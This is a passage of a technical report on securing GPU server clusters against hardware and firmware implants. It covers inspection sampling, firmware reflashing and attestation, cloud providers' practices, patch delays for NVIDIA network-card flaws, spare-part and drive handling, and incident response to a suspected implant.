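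The supplier also must not be able to predict the sample, so the operator should choose the serial numbers at random after delivery. A known weak point justifies extra inspections. If all ten implants were in one shipment of 50 servers that had passed through an unfamiliar reseller, inspecting 12 of those servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one implant.

Firmware rewriting and attestation have to cover every machine, because sampling is close to useless against an attacker who alters a single server. Sampling is for checks that take too long to run on every machine.

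### Staff time and idle servers

At ten minutes a chip, reading the BMC and UEFI flash of 258 servers takes 86 hours. If opening, photographing and closing each server takes another hour, the total is 344 hours, or almost nine weeks for one technician, while 1,000 servers sit idle. Ten technicians would finish in under a week for about the same wages. Idle GPUs cost far more than technicians, so hiring ten makes sense.

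Much of the quarantine can overlap with tests that servers undergo anyway. *Proactive prevention* (Ketkar and abhijithmp) describes how Google Cloud tests new and repaired GPU servers for between a few hours and several days before customers get them. These tests look for manufacturing faults, not implants. While technicians examine the sample, an operator can rewrite the firmware on the rest of the quarantined batch and then run similar tests on it. Even if the security checks add a full week, the delay is about 0.5% of a four-year service life.

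### What large operators have published

Carne, writing for Oracle's cloud business, gives the most detailed account. He describes a custom root of trust in every server that starts before almost everything else. The root of trust erases the BMC's storage by sending electrical signals to the BMC's pins, then writes a verified image, without running the old firmware. The clean BMC rewrites the UEFI flash, and the server starts from that UEFI. Oracle then rewrites the firmware on the network cards, NVMe drives and GPUs, in some cases by forcing a component to start from its permanent code. Oracle's engineers recorded the signals to confirm that the erase commands were sent.

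Oracle wipes hardware when it arrives and after each customer leaves. If a wipe fails, the server stays out of use until the security team has investigated. Carne doesn't report how often wipes fail. Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* indicates that the practice was still in place in 2026.

Carne also explains why Oracle rejected two cheaper options. Secure boot depends largely on UEFI code, which is complex and has had many flaws. Preventing customers from changing firmware would have stopped them from using features they wanted.

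Google relies more on attestation. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a signed policy for each machine that lists every root of trust, along with its identity, its location and the firmware it should report. Before sending work to a machine, the scheduler requests signed measurements and compares them with the policy. Google keeps the policy on the machine, and the verifier has its own copies of the public keys and the revocation list, so the check needs no outside service. This makes it a good model for an isolated cluster.

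Google adds a second barrier on machines with its Titan chip. According to Google (2024), each machine needs a credential to communicate with other machines, and the chip releases it only if the machine started with the intended firmware. After a serious firmware flaw, Google issues new credentials that machines with the old firmware can't decrypt.

Microsoft works at a similar scale, with thousands of its servers undergoing maintenance every day, and it verifies each one before running customers' workloads on it. It keeps its identity records in a ledger designed so that even highly privileged staff can't change them unnoticed.

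These companies design much of their own hardware, and a buyer of B300 servers can't add Oracle's component or Google's Titan to a finished machine. The buyer can still adopt Oracle's cleaning order and Google's rule that a server gets no work until it has passed its checks.

### How long a fix takes to arrive

NVIDIA's fixes for its network cards usually go to the server maker and then to the owner. Dell's 2026 notices for PowerEdge servers show how long the first step can take. DOCA, in the table, is NVIDIA's software kit for its DPUs and network cards.

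| Flaw | NVIDIA's bulletin | Dell's notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23263, DOCA-Host | July 2025 | February 18, 2026 | About 7 months |
| CVE-2025-23262, ConnectX-6 to ConnectX-8 | September 2, 2025 | February 26, 2026 | 177 days |
| CVE-2025-23262, ConnectX-5 | September 2, 2025 | March 11, 2026 | 190 days |
| CVE-2025-23299, ConnectX-5 to ConnectX-8 | October 21, 2025 | March 3, 2026 | 133 days |

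The Dell dates come from Dell's *DSA-2026-108* (2026) and *DSA-2026-119* (2026), and from the March notice for CVE-2025-23299. NVIDIA's dates for the second and third flaws come from the vulnerability database Vulners, in its *Security Bulletin* (2025) and an October entry. The delays are upper limits because Dell may have put a package on its website before publishing the notice. Dell has no package for BlueField cards and refers their owners to NVIDIA.

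Attackers can study a fix as soon as it is public. The UAE Cyber Security Council was circulating an advisory on the September fixes a day after NVIDIA's bulletin. However, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) includes a CISA assessment of the October flaw, dated the day after NVIDIA's bulletin, that found no exploitation.

Isolated clusters add a further delay, since an operator who imports updates every three months might install the September fix almost nine months after NVIDIA announced it. Installing NVIDIA's own packages would be faster, but a card sold by a server maker may accept only that maker's build, so the buyer should settle in the contract which builds the card will accept.

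Waiting for a notice about a particular flaw is also a poor way to decide when to update. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23350, which lets someone with access to a virtual function run code on a ConnectX or BlueField card. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) gives the fixed version on the main release line as 46.3008. Dell's notices from February and March 2026 already listed a later version, 46.3048, for most cards, so customers who had installed it were apparently protected before the flaw became public. The ConnectX-6 VPI was an exception, because Dell listed version 43.3608, which is older than the fix on that card's release line.

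NVIDIA published three releases of its long-term network firmware between October 2025 and February 2026, according to its release list. A reasonable routine is to import the current release of everything each quarter, and to do an extra import when attackers could exploit a flaw from inside the cluster.

### Updates, spare parts, laptops and old drives

The computer that downloads updates is exposed to the internet, so it shouldn't have any other use. Write-once discs are safer than USB sticks for carrying the files into the servers' network, because malware there can't write stolen data to a finished disc. The operator should install each update on a few servers and attest them before updating the rest. Google automatically stops a rollout when attestation failures start to rise, and a smaller operator can do this by hand.

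Some recovery files also have to be on site before anything goes wrong. NVIDIA's procedure for restoring a missing secure boot certificate on a BlueField card relies on a recovery image that the owner has already prepared. One image works for all cards with the same configuration.

Operators should ideally buy spare parts with the original servers and put them through the same acceptance checks. Firmware on spares becomes outdated in storage, so technicians should reflash it when they install the part. They should treat a board returned from repair as new hardware and repeat the acceptance checks. The list of expected hardware identities has to be updated with each swap, and a second person should approve the update. Otherwise, anyone who can edit the list can admit a malicious part.

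Technicians have legitimate reasons to open servers, so a dishonest technician is hard to spot. Google (2024) lists ways such a person could tamper with a server, including attaching malicious hardware to a USB or PCIe connector, connecting a debugging tool to the motherboard and installing altered firmware. Google's motherboards leave out debug ports and signal when someone inserts or removes a card. Operators of ordinary servers can send technicians in pairs, photograph the board after each repair and attest the server before it returns to service. Maintenance laptops should belong to the cluster and never leave it. A contractor who needs a diagnostic program can hand it over to be imported like any other update.

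Drives are the largest store of data that can leave the site. Oracle destroys failed drives inside its data centers and tracks each one. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that media that held customer data stay under the company's control until staff have securely decommissioned them. Google uses metal detectors to catch people carrying drives out. Google Cloud has described writing zeros to retired hard drives and checking the result. On an SSD, that would miss the spare area, so operators of clusters that hold valuable weights should shred their drives.

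Manufacturers often require the buyer to return a failed part under warranty. Buyers should negotiate the right to keep failed drives and DPUs, though returning a GPU may be unavoidable given its price. If the operator changes the cluster's encryption keys before a part leaves, any key hidden in its flash can't decrypt data encrypted afterwards. Copies of the weights encrypted with the old keys remain at risk unless the operator has destroyed or re-encrypted them.

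### Responding to a suspected implant

Most alarms will be false. Google attributes most failed attestations to bugs in software rollouts, and its repair system responds by automatically reimaging the machine. Reimaging makes sense for a huge fleet, but it is a poor response to a suspected implant because it overwrites evidence on the drives and leaves the firmware unchanged.

If a second report, requested with a new nonce, also fails and no recent update explains it, the operator should block all of the server's ports at the switches, including those for the BMC and DPUs. The server should stay on at first, to preserve any code that exists only in memory. If the server is erasing disks or damaging hardware, stopping it matters more than saving the evidence, and someone should immediately pull every power cable.

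After isolating the server, staff save the switch logs, the signed reports and whatever memory they can collect. They then unplug it, photograph the boards, remove the drives and copy the flash chips twice. The maker or a national cybersecurity agency may recognize code that the operator can't identify. Other servers that share a shipment, an update package, a batch of spare parts or a technician with the suspect machine should go back into quarantine.

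The choice between rewriting and scrapping depends mostly on whether the operator can verify the rewrite. A technician can rewrite the BMC and UEFI chips with an external programmer and read them back, without running any of the old code. This takes less than an hour and saves a very expensive machine. But it may not be enough, because an attacker who controlled the BMC could have reached other components too, and finding one implant doesn't show that it was the only one.

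Scrapping is better for parts whose firmware nobody can read back, such as drives and power supplies, and for any board with an added chip. The operator should store scrapped parts as evidence until the investigation ends, then destroy them. On a B300, the operator can replace the motherboard tray, network cards and drives, and keep the GPU tray after its firmware has been rewritten under supervision. If the cluster holds very valuable model weights, the rebuilt server is probably best used for less sensitive work.

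Neither choice helps if the malicious code is in the maker's own signed release. The operator then has to install an earlier release that analysts have cleared, if the hardware accepts one, or keep the affected servers unplugged until the maker publishes a clean version.
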